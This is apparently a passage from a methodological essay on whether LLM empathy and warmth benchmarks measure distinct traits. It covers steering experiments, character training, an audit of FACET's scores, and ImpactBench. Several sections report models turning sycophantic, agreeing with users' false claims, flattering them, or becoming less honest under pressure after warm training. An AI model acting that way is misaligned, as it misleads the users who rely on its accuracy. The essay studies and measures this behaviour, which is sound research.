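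This is a serious objection, but the two experiments differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Shi's team used only small models and trained them on about ten times as many conversations, which can erase more of their earlier knowledge. Shi's team also used multiple-choice versions of two of the four shared benchmarks, whereas Ibrahim's team had models answer in their own words. The sycophancy test could detect little harm because the models resisted the user's view only 4% to 6% of the time even before this training.

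A second experiment by Shi's team counts against the claim in their paper's title. They trained the same models on 4,803 examples chosen to match the tests, either with a warm tone throughout or with a tone suited to each subject. On MASK, the test of honesty under pressure, the uniformly warm versions' scores fell from 50% to 27%, from 31% to 22% and from 68% to 55%. All three ended up less honest than the versions with a varied tone. Warmth that doesn't suit the subject therefore seems to reduce honesty, but how much it contributes to the general loss of accuracy is still unclear. Running the neutral control on models as large as GPT-4o would help to measure that contribution.

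Shi and colleagues also tested SocioT Warmth, the automatic score that Ibrahim's team used to track warmth during training. The score compares how likely a text is after phrases such as "My friend said" and "The stranger said". When people judged which of two replies was more empathetic, SocioT matched their choice only 31% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4o as a judge. This doesn't undermine Ibrahim's experiment, which was about warmth and also had human ratings. But a builder who used SocioT to measure empathy would commit the jingle fallacy.

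### Steering a trait inside the model

*Activation steering* changes a model without retraining it. The tester records the model's internal activity during replies that show a trait and during replies that don't, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{with trait}} - \bar h_{\text{without trait}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the model's activity at some point in its processing, and $\alpha$ sets how hard the tester pushes it in the direction $v$. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere introduced persona vectors, which automate this process from a plain description of a trait. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that capability scores in that work fell as the steering got stronger.

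The cleanest test of whether steered traits are distinct comes from Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. They separated agreement with a user's false claim, agreement with a true claim, and flattery. They used only questions whose answers the model knew, so that ignorance would not pass for sycophancy. For each direction, they compared the change in the target behaviour with the largest change in either of the others:

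$$s = \frac{|\text{change in target}|}{\max(1,\ |\text{largest other change}|)}$$

Changes are in percentage points, and the 1 keeps a tiny side effect from producing an enormous ratio. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering for false agreement changed that behaviour by 16.6 points on average and the most affected other behaviour by 1.0. The effect was less isolated when Llama 8B was steered for flattery, which changed by 38.8 points while the most affected other behaviour changed by 7.9. These tests used simple sums and facts, and on harder questions the ratio for false agreement was 4.5. Still, a single "sycophancy" score can clearly hide behaviours that change separately.

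Warmth and sycophancy have proved harder to separate. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, away from sycophancy. This lowered its sycophancy score from 85% to 46%, but also lowered its warmth score from 61.5% to 26.5%. Steering towards warmth left sycophancy almost unchanged, but this is weak evidence of independence because warmth rose by only 4.5 points. When the researchers mathematically separated the steering directions for the two traits and steered both at once, warmth reached 43%, compared with 30% without the separation. Overlap between the directions therefore explained part of the link, but not all of it.

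Other side effects have been smaller. In *PERSONA* (2026), making a model more nervous also made it more careless, but the increase in carelessness was 18% as large as the increase in nervousness. The geometry inside a model does not reliably predict such effects. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that steering a model along one internal direction reduced sycophantic agreement to 9% while agreement with well-established facts stayed at 72%, even though the direction overlapped about equally with both kinds of agreement.

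Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, found the reverse. His directions for autonomy, tool use, persistence, risk-taking and deference hardly overlapped inside the model, yet all five made it ask the user for help less often. He concluded that they shared a single dimension of agency. But he measured both autonomy and deference by whether the model asked for help, scored in opposite directions. A model that did nothing would also count as autonomous, which matters because the directions for persistence and risk-taking mostly suppressed action.

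Yap's study also illustrates Borsboom's point that a signal can predict a trait very well without helping to produce it. Two directions in the model's internal activity predicted their traits equally well, each accounting for about 79% of the variation. Steering along the direction for tool use changed what the model did, while steering along the one for risk-taking only suppressed its behaviour.

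Steering experiments also need a placebo condition. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, steered four models to be high or low on each of the Big Five traits. All ten settings raised scores on following instructions, by 11 to 15 points on average, and lowered scores on BIG-Bench Hard. Because the high and low settings of each trait shifted scores in the same direction, the trait itself can't explain the shared effect. The difference between the two settings is more informative. For agreeableness, it averaged 8 points across models and tests, although its direction varied.

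### Training a whole character

Maiya and colleagues trained three small models (Llama 8B, Qwen 7B and Gemma 4B) to adopt 11 characters, including loving, sarcastic, sycophantic and malicious ones. They wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each character. A stronger model produced examples by acting out the statements, and the trained model then produced more by writing about itself and talking to itself in character.

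To see which traits changed, the researchers repeatedly had a model choose one of two traits to adopt, drawn from a list of about 150, and a judge inferred the choice from its reply. Training for either the loving character or one devoted to human flourishing made models less likely to choose traits such as arrogance. The flourishing character put more weight on ethics and less on sycophancy, while the loving one was gentler. The three models' rankings of the traits correlated 0.44 on average before training and 0.87 after training for the loving character. If several companies train towards similar characters, their models' traits may therefore rise and fall together because of that training, even if nothing else connects the traits.

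The researchers report little effect on capability except in the malicious character. But in their results, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving character and 47.9% with the flourishing one. Its score on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, rose from 59.5% to about 70% with both. Because the two characters produced nearly the same changes, the training procedure is more likely to be the cause than either character.

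The malicious Llama's MMLU score fell from 67.4% to 53.9%. Its statements encouraged plausible but misleading answers, so it may still have known the right ones. A change in how a model tends to answer can therefore look like a loss of capability.

### A design to copy

A benchmark builder can start with a set of ordinary conversations and one model whose weights are public. A second model rewrites every reply as a plain paraphrase, a warmer version and a colder version, keeping the facts the same and the length similar. The builder trains a separate copy of the first model on each set of rewrites. The effect of warmth is the difference in score between the warm copy and the paraphrase copy, because their training was otherwise the same. The cold copy shows whether the score also falls when warmth does.

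To raise a model's capability without changing its style, the builder trains another copy on correct solutions to problems the original fails, and a control copy on solutions to problems the original already solves. The rewriting model puts both sets of solutions into the original's usual style. Raters should not be able to tell the two copies apart from their replies to everyday messages.

One more comparison needs no training. The rewriting model adds sympathetic phrases to the original model's finished replies and changes nothing else, so if a reply to the tenant left her promise to pay in the email, the rewritten reply does too.

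The builder then scores every version on the empathy benchmark, capability, sycophancy, honesty, refusals, length, and conduct on requests like the tenant's. Refusals are included because *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) suggests that trait directions may be partly entangled with refusal. To make the changes comparable, the builder divides each one by that score's standard deviation across models on the market. If warm training raises the empathy score by 0.9 standard deviations, sycophancy by 0.6 and capability by 0.1, the benchmark is clearly separate from capability but not yet from sycophancy.

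| What the score measures | Warm training, capability fixed | Capability training, style fixed | Sympathetic phrases added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A distinct trait | Rises, and conduct improves on unfamiliar requests | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |
| Capability under another name | Hardly changes | Rises | Hardly changes |
| Mere style | Rises, but conduct stays the same | Hardly changes | Rises about as much as with warm training |

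If the score measures a broad ability beneath the general factor, like the one MacCann's team found in people, both kinds of training should change it. If neither does, the training may have failed, so people should first confirm that the copy trained to be warm seems warmer.

A claim that capability stayed fixed needs a margin, such as 2 points either way, and enough questions to test it. With error rates near 20%, comparing the two copies on 500 questions gives a 95% interval of about 5 points either way. Narrowing that to 2 points takes about 3,100 questions, or fewer if both copies tend to miss the same ones. Results also vary by chance from one training run to the next, and more questions don't remove that variation, so the builder should train each version at least three times.

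The sycophancy scorer also needs a check, because it may count warmth itself as sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) provides 50 pairs of replies for this purpose. The replies in each pair share a warm opening and the same reasoning, but one endorses what the user wants and the other gives the conclusion that the facts support. A good scorer should flag only the first. An existing scorer flagged some warm replies that the paper's own judge did not.

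### When two scores change together

If an intervention changes warmth but not sycophancy, the two scores can't be measuring exactly the same thing. If both change, the result is harder to interpret. They could still be separate attributes, because training for warmth may teach gentle wording and agreement separately. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), 9 of 13 models were more sycophantic when playing more agreeable characters. That could mean that agreeableness produces sycophancy, or only that the models were trained on many stories in which agreeable people give in.

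The builder can test this by training four copies instead of two. Two learn from warm replies and two from plain ones. Within each pair, one copy learns from replies that go along with users' mistakes and the other from replies that correct them. If the two copies trained on corrections are equally resistant to sycophancy, warm wording isn't enough to cause it. The choice of training conversations can weaken the link. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) kept models warm while making them less likely to comply with harmful requests, though the models lost a modest amount of general knowledge.

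Researchers might be able to change warmth and sycophancy independently in any model they test, even if the two rise together across the models companies sell. A warmth benchmark would then measure a real and separate attribute, but customers who had already seen sycophancy scores would learn little from its ranking. Benchmark builders therefore have to report both the experiment and the correlations across models on sale.

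## A complete audit of one published benchmark

FACET (Functional Affective Competence and Empathy Test) is a good benchmark to audit because its builders published every model's score on every task. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model can be good at recognising feelings and bad at talking to the person who has them. If they are right, a single emotional intelligence score will mislead anyone who relies on it. They tested nine models released in 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so their results provide little direct evidence about the models on sale at the end of 2026.

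### What FACET asks a model to do

FACET has 480 items, each in English and Chinese. Of these, 300 have fixed answers, split into five tasks of 60. In the first task, the model reads an account of someone's feelings and picks the emotion from a list of 62. In the second, it picks from the same list after reading a dialogue in which a speaker hides a feeling. In the other three, it predicts how someone will feel, chooses the best response to an awkward situation, and grades a suicide risk from 1 to 5. The accuracy score is the average of the five tasks' percentages.

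The remaining 180 items test interaction. The model writes a reply to someone in distress, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compares it with another model's reply on one of five qualities: matching the user's tone, showing understanding, helping the user explore the feeling, helping them cope with it, and sounding natural. Gemini picks the better reply and grades how much better it is, and a program turns these verdicts into Elo-style ratings.

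### The claim and the answer key

Lv and colleagues took their theory from the four-branch model behind the MSCEIT, but their benchmark matches it only loosely. No task clearly tests the second branch, using emotions to aid thought, and the naturalness score depends partly on punctuation and colloquial phrasing, which are not part of the model.

They also never say what result would have refuted their claim. As evidence of construct validity, they cite the fact that FACET sorts models into types, such as "cognitive-dominant" models that rank higher on accuracy than on interaction. But any two sets of scores will produce types, so finding them doesn't validate the test. If both sets were unrelated random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, the gap between a model's two scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.4, and roughly one gap in six would be larger than 2. GPT-5's gap in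 Chinese was 3.11, which may well be real.

The answer key comes from a panel of psychologists and psychotherapists. Language models drafted most of the items, and the experts then filtered and revised them. One of the drafting models, Claude Sonnet 4, was also one of the nine test-takers, which could have given it a small advantage.

A bigger problem is that the list of 62 emotions includes several similar ones, such as annoyance, irritability, anger, dissatisfaction, aversion, disgust and contempt, and a near miss on a question with one answer earns nothing. In one scenario, a junior employee responds to vague criticism by asking for specific suggestions. Most models called the hidden emotion "grievance", but the answer key lists aversion or dissatisfaction. No model scored above 38.33% on hidden emotions in English, which Lv's team calls a universal bottleneck. They report no scores from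 ordinary people, so nobody can tell whether the models read people badly or the labels are hard to guess.

The answer key for awkward situations is also open to dispute. In one item, a bride asks the best man whether he has noticed anything unusual about the groom, who misbehaved at his bachelor party. The correct answer in the key is to advise her to postpone the wedding if her doubts persist. Suggesting that she talk to the groom earns no credit, though many sensible people would choose it.

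Lv and colleagues checked their model judge against three experts, who labelled replies to 75 questions. Gemini's overall agreement with the experts was a kappa of 0.641. GPT-5's was slightly higher, at 0.665, but the team preferred Gemini because it was more consistent across the five qualities and better at detecting formulaic replies. On naturalness, Gemini's agreement was 0.57 and GPT-5's was 0.43. Choosing Gemini was reasonable. It was also one of the models tested, but it ranked only third in Chinese and seventh in English, so its scores didn't obviously favour its own replies.

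### Recomputing the main result

GPT-5 came second on accuracy in both languages, but eighth on interaction in English and last in Chinese. Kimi-k2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came sixth and seventh on accuracy, but first and second on interaction. When the judge compared the two models' English replies and declared a winner, GPT-5 won only 1.4% of the comparisons, too few to be explained by chance.

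But two striking examples aren't enough to establish a pattern across nine models. The table below gives the published averages. Each "product" is the difference between a model's accuracy and the average accuracy, multiplied by the difference between its interaction rating and the average rating. It is positive when a model is above average on both or below average on both.

| Model | Accuracy, English | Interaction, English | Product | Accuracy, Chinese | Interaction, Chinese | Product |
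|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 53.78 | 949.23 | −694 | 63.02 | 824.90 | −1,683 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.44 | 1040.63 | −341 | 64.30 | 1087.87 | 394 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.39 | 1078.68 | 1 | 57.58 | 994.48 | −111 |
| Grok 4 | 47.06 | 1089.20 | −15 | 57.52 | 975.49 | −149 |
| Kimi-k2 | 46.89 | 1262.93 | −280 | 51.78 | 1213.84 | −604 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.78 | 891.36 | 1,614 | 47.11 | 995.83 | 395 |
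| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.00 | 1164.09 | −378 | 55.85 | 1054.37 | 5 |
| GLM-4.5 | 43.67 | 1149.76 | −338 | 46.67 | 996.70 | 409 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 49.67 | 1079.55 | 1 | 54.19 | 1251.65 | −238 |

The correlation is the sum of the products divided by a measure of how widely the two sets of scores spread:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar x)^2 \, \sum (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

Before rounding, the English products add up to −429 and the Chinese ones to −1,582. This gives

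$$r_{\text{English}} = \frac{-429}{\sqrt{257.3 \times 99{,}700}} \approx -0.08, \qquad r_{\text{Chinese}} = \frac{-1{,}582}{\sqrt{306.2 \times 133{,}705}} \approx -0.25$$

The usual 95% interval for a correlation from $n$ models is

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

With nine models, the ± term is 0.80, which gives intervals of −0.71 to 0.61 in English and −0.78 to 0.50 in Chinese. The data therefore fit a strong negative relation between accuracy and interaction, no relation, or a fairly strong positive one. The published interaction averages aren't plain means of the five ratings, but using plain means hardly changes the English result (−0.07).

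Removing a single model can also change the correlations a lot. Without Qwen3, which did badly on everything in English, the English correlation falls from −0.08 to −0.69. Without GPT-5, the English correlation rises to 0.08 and the Chinese one to 0.07. A benchmark builder who left out Qwen3 could have concluded that reading emotions well makes a model worse at comforting people.

### Three explanations for the same numbers

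Lv and colleagues favour the explanation that accuracy and interaction are separate skills. Their data give this some support, because the gaps between models' accuracy and interaction scores tend to recur across languages. After rescaling, a model's gap in English correlates 0.72 with its gap in Chinese (95% interval 0.10 to 0.94). Run-to-run noise alone would not produce this correlation. But both languages use the same judge and translations of the same scenarios, so a quirk of either could also produce it.

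A single shared skill could also produce these results if the measures were noisy enough. FACET's paper gives no reliability for its scores, but the two languages can be treated as two rough versions of the test. Across the nine models, accuracy in English correlates 0.87 with accuracy in Chinese, while the interaction ratings correlate only 0.55. If those figures were the reliabilities, even identical skills would correlate only √(0.87 × 0.55), or 0.69, on average. That is above the top of the English interval (0.61), which counts against a single skill. A single skill would fit that interval if the reliability of the interaction ratings were about 0.43, which is easily possible with only nine models. To fit the Chinese interval, the reliability would have to be lower still, about 0.29. A single skill is therefore harder to defend than two partly related ones, but the data don't exclude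 it.

The two halves of FACET also differ in format. One scores whether a model picks the expected label, and the other scores its written replies, with Gemini as the judge. Gemini is instructed to penalise English replies of more than 300 words and, when scoring naturalness, replies with more than three suggestions. These rules worked against GPT-5, which tended to offer lists of possible solutions. In English it came second of nine on helping users cope, but last on matching their tone and on sounding natural. Its poor average reflects its manner at least as much as the help it gave, and a user like the grieving tenant might accept a stiff reply if it told her to check her lease.

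One result in the published scores doesn't fit a simple division between fixed-answer and free-text tasks. The task about awkward situations has fixed answers, yet models' scores on it correlate with their interaction ratings at 0.87 in English and 0.46 in Chinese. The same scores have almost no correlation with the average of the other four fixed-answer tasks (0.08 in English and −0.07 in Chinese). The reason may be that classifying a person's state is a different skill from judging what to say to them. Format could also still explain the difference, since three of the other four tasks use the list of 62 emotions. The pattern was found after the fact in nine models, and their highest and lowest English scores on the task differ by fewer than eight questions out of 60. It should be tested in a planned study with new items, where models both choose and write responses to the same situations.

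### What is missing and what survives

The most useful addition would be a capability score for each of the nine models. Lv and colleagues conclude that emotional skills do not scale uniformly with general intelligence or model size, but they don't compare FACET scores with either. GPT-5 and Gemini lead on accuracy, as one would expect if accuracy mostly measured general capability. In that case, interaction might be the part of FACET that measures something new, or it might measure conversational style. Lv and colleagues could have taken capability scores from public leaderboards with almost no extra work.

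Checking reliability would have been nearly as easy. GPT-5's English score on awkward situations is 57.22%, which a single run of 60 right-or-wrong questions can't produce. In one run, 34 correct answers make 56.67% and 35 make 58.33%. The published figures must average several runs, so the team evidently had data on how much the scores varied between runs. Splitting the items into halves and comparing the rankings would also have shown how well the ranking held across scenarios.

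FACET has no outside criterion either. Nobody knows whether people feel better or make better decisions after talking to Kimi-k2 than after talking to GPT-5.

Several of the paper's findings still hold. Every model scored lower on hidden emotions than on openly expressed ones. Under FACET's rules, GPT-5 does much better on the fixed-answer questions than on the judge-scored tasks, and Kimi-k2 shows the opposite pattern in both languages, so anyone choosing among these nine models should look at the two averages separately.

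The study's results do not support the general conclusion that emotional intelligence in language models is fragmented. They also do not support the suggestion that training on human feedback produces a statistical imitation of empathy, because the study never compares a model before and after such training. Both claims remain reasonable hypotheses.

### ImpactBench

A much larger benchmark has some of the same gaps. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) combines material from 26 benchmarks into 809 metrics, each describing one behaviour. Of these, 460 describe desirable behaviours, such as encouraging the user's human relationships, and 349 describe harmful ones, such as excessive flattery. For each metric, a model has six conversations of up to six turns with simulated users who try to provoke a failure. Half of these users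 are teenagers and half are adults. A judge then decides whether the behaviour occurred.

Ten models had 48,540 conversations in all. They showed the desirable behaviour 68.7% of the time and avoided the harmful one 53.1% of the time. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* explains that these are results of stress tests, not estimates of how often models misbehave in ordinary use.

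ImpactBench and FACET can favour different replies. Lv and colleagues praise Gemini for telling a frightened user "let me give you a hug, a tight hug". ImpactBench counts pet names, declarations of love and claims to have feelings about the user as harmful, so a model trained to do well on FACET's naturalness score could do worse on ImpactBench. Neither standard is obviously wrong, but two benchmarks that both seem to reward caring behaviour may lead developers to train models in opposite ways.

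Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report that the judge matched the majority of human experts in 83.3% of cases (kappa 0.667). That is good agreement, but the experts reviewed only 18 of the 809 metrics. Of the 162 conversations, 126 had only one expert rater, so the "majority" was often one person. On the four metrics with several reviewers, agreement among the experts ranged from 0.121 to 0.538, where 0 is chance. It was lowest on whether a model supports a learner step by step.

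The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was one of the ten models tested. It ranked second on both kinds of behaviour, behind another OpenAI model. Both models may have deserved their ranks, but only a judge from another company could rule out favouritism. Every model failed every time on one set of harmful behaviours, which involved intruding on users' planning. The team sensibly says that the scoring guide needs checking before anyone attributes these failures to the models.

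Archiwaranguprok's team concludes that a model's behaviour is a profile of strengths and weaknesses, not a single capability. The rankings only partly support this. A model's rank on desirable behaviours correlates 0.94 with its rank on harmful ones. Each component benchmark also tends to rank models much as the rest of the suite does. The median correlation is 0.73 for desirable behaviours and 0.80 for harmful ones, not far below the 0.81 for a typical capability benchmark in Ren's data. ImpactBench may therefore contain a strong general factor, but without capability scores we can't tell whether it is the same factor that capability benchmarks share.

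The public site converts scores into letter grades on an "AI Nutrition Label". GPT-5.6 Luna gets a B− for 0.71 and Claude Sonnet 5 gets a C+ for 0.69. A parent comparing the two would probably read too much into the difference in grades.

### Five benchmarks compared

The table below applies the same questions to five benchmarks. For EQ-Bench, it covers the original 2023 version. "Reported" means the builders published some evidence, however weak, that the answer is yes. "Contradicted" means published numbers suggest the answer is no. "Not tested" means the main published results contain no evidence either way.

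| Question | FACET | EQ-Bench | AttuneBench | HEART | ImpactBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the builders define what they score? | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| Do people's judgments support the answer key or judge? | Reported | Not tested | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| Does the ranking hold with other scenarios or users? | Not tested | Not tested | Reported | Not tested | Reported |
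| Is the score distinct from general capability? | Not tested | Contradicted | Not tested | Reported | Not tested |
| Is it distinct from agreeableness and sycophancy? | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Do different ways of measuring the same thing agree? | Contradicted | Contradicted | Contradicted | Reported | Not tested |
| Does it improve predictions of an outside outcome? | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
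| Does it respond as predicted when a tester changes the trait? | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

EQ-Bench's two "contradicted" entries refer to its 0.97 correlation with MMLU and its weak agreement with SECEU, which may be due to problems with SECEU. For *HEART*, the evidence of distinctness is its 0.70 correlation with a capability index. The evidence of agreement between methods is that human raters and model judges prefer the same reply about 80% of the time, as often as human raters agree with each other. But both groups compare the same replies using the same scoring guide, so the methods are not very different.

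An average score on AttuneBench would hide a difference between users. Lubrano and colleagues found that all 11 models were worse at tracking the moods of participants with a mental health diagnosis than those of other participants (0.202 against 0.310 on the benchmark's emotion-label score, which gives credit for near misses). With 11 participants, a few individuals could account for the gap, but it affects the people for whom an empathy score may matter most.

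A buyer would learn the most from the three rows where every benchmark is marked "not tested". Those rows are also the most expensive to fill, except for the comparison with sycophancy, for which public tests already exist.

### The minimum a benchmark paper should report

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* points out that readers interpret a benchmark score as measuring a hidden property of the model. A paper that calls that property "empathy", "warmth" or "character" should report at least the following.

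1. **The claim.** What the score measures, what it leaves out, which models and situations it covers, and what result the builders decided in advance would refute it.
2. **The answer key.** Who decided the answers, how often they disagreed, and how ordinary people score on the same items.
3. **The judge.** Its full instructions, its agreement with each expert on each quality, the experts' agreement with one another, and the ranking under a judge from a different company.
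4. **The scores.** Every model's result on every part of the test, with the exact model version, settings and average reply length. FACET's table of scores is a good example.
5. **The reliability of the ranking.** How well it holds across new scenarios and repeated runs, reported separately for each part of the test.
6. **The overlap with capability.** A capability score for the same models, and its correlation with the new score before and after correction for noise, with a 95% interval.
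7. **The overlap with other measures.** Correlations with another test of the same construct in a different format, and with at least one test of sycophancy.
8. **The use.** How much the score improves the prediction of an outcome that users care about, with capability already in the formula. If nobody has tested this, the abstract should say so.
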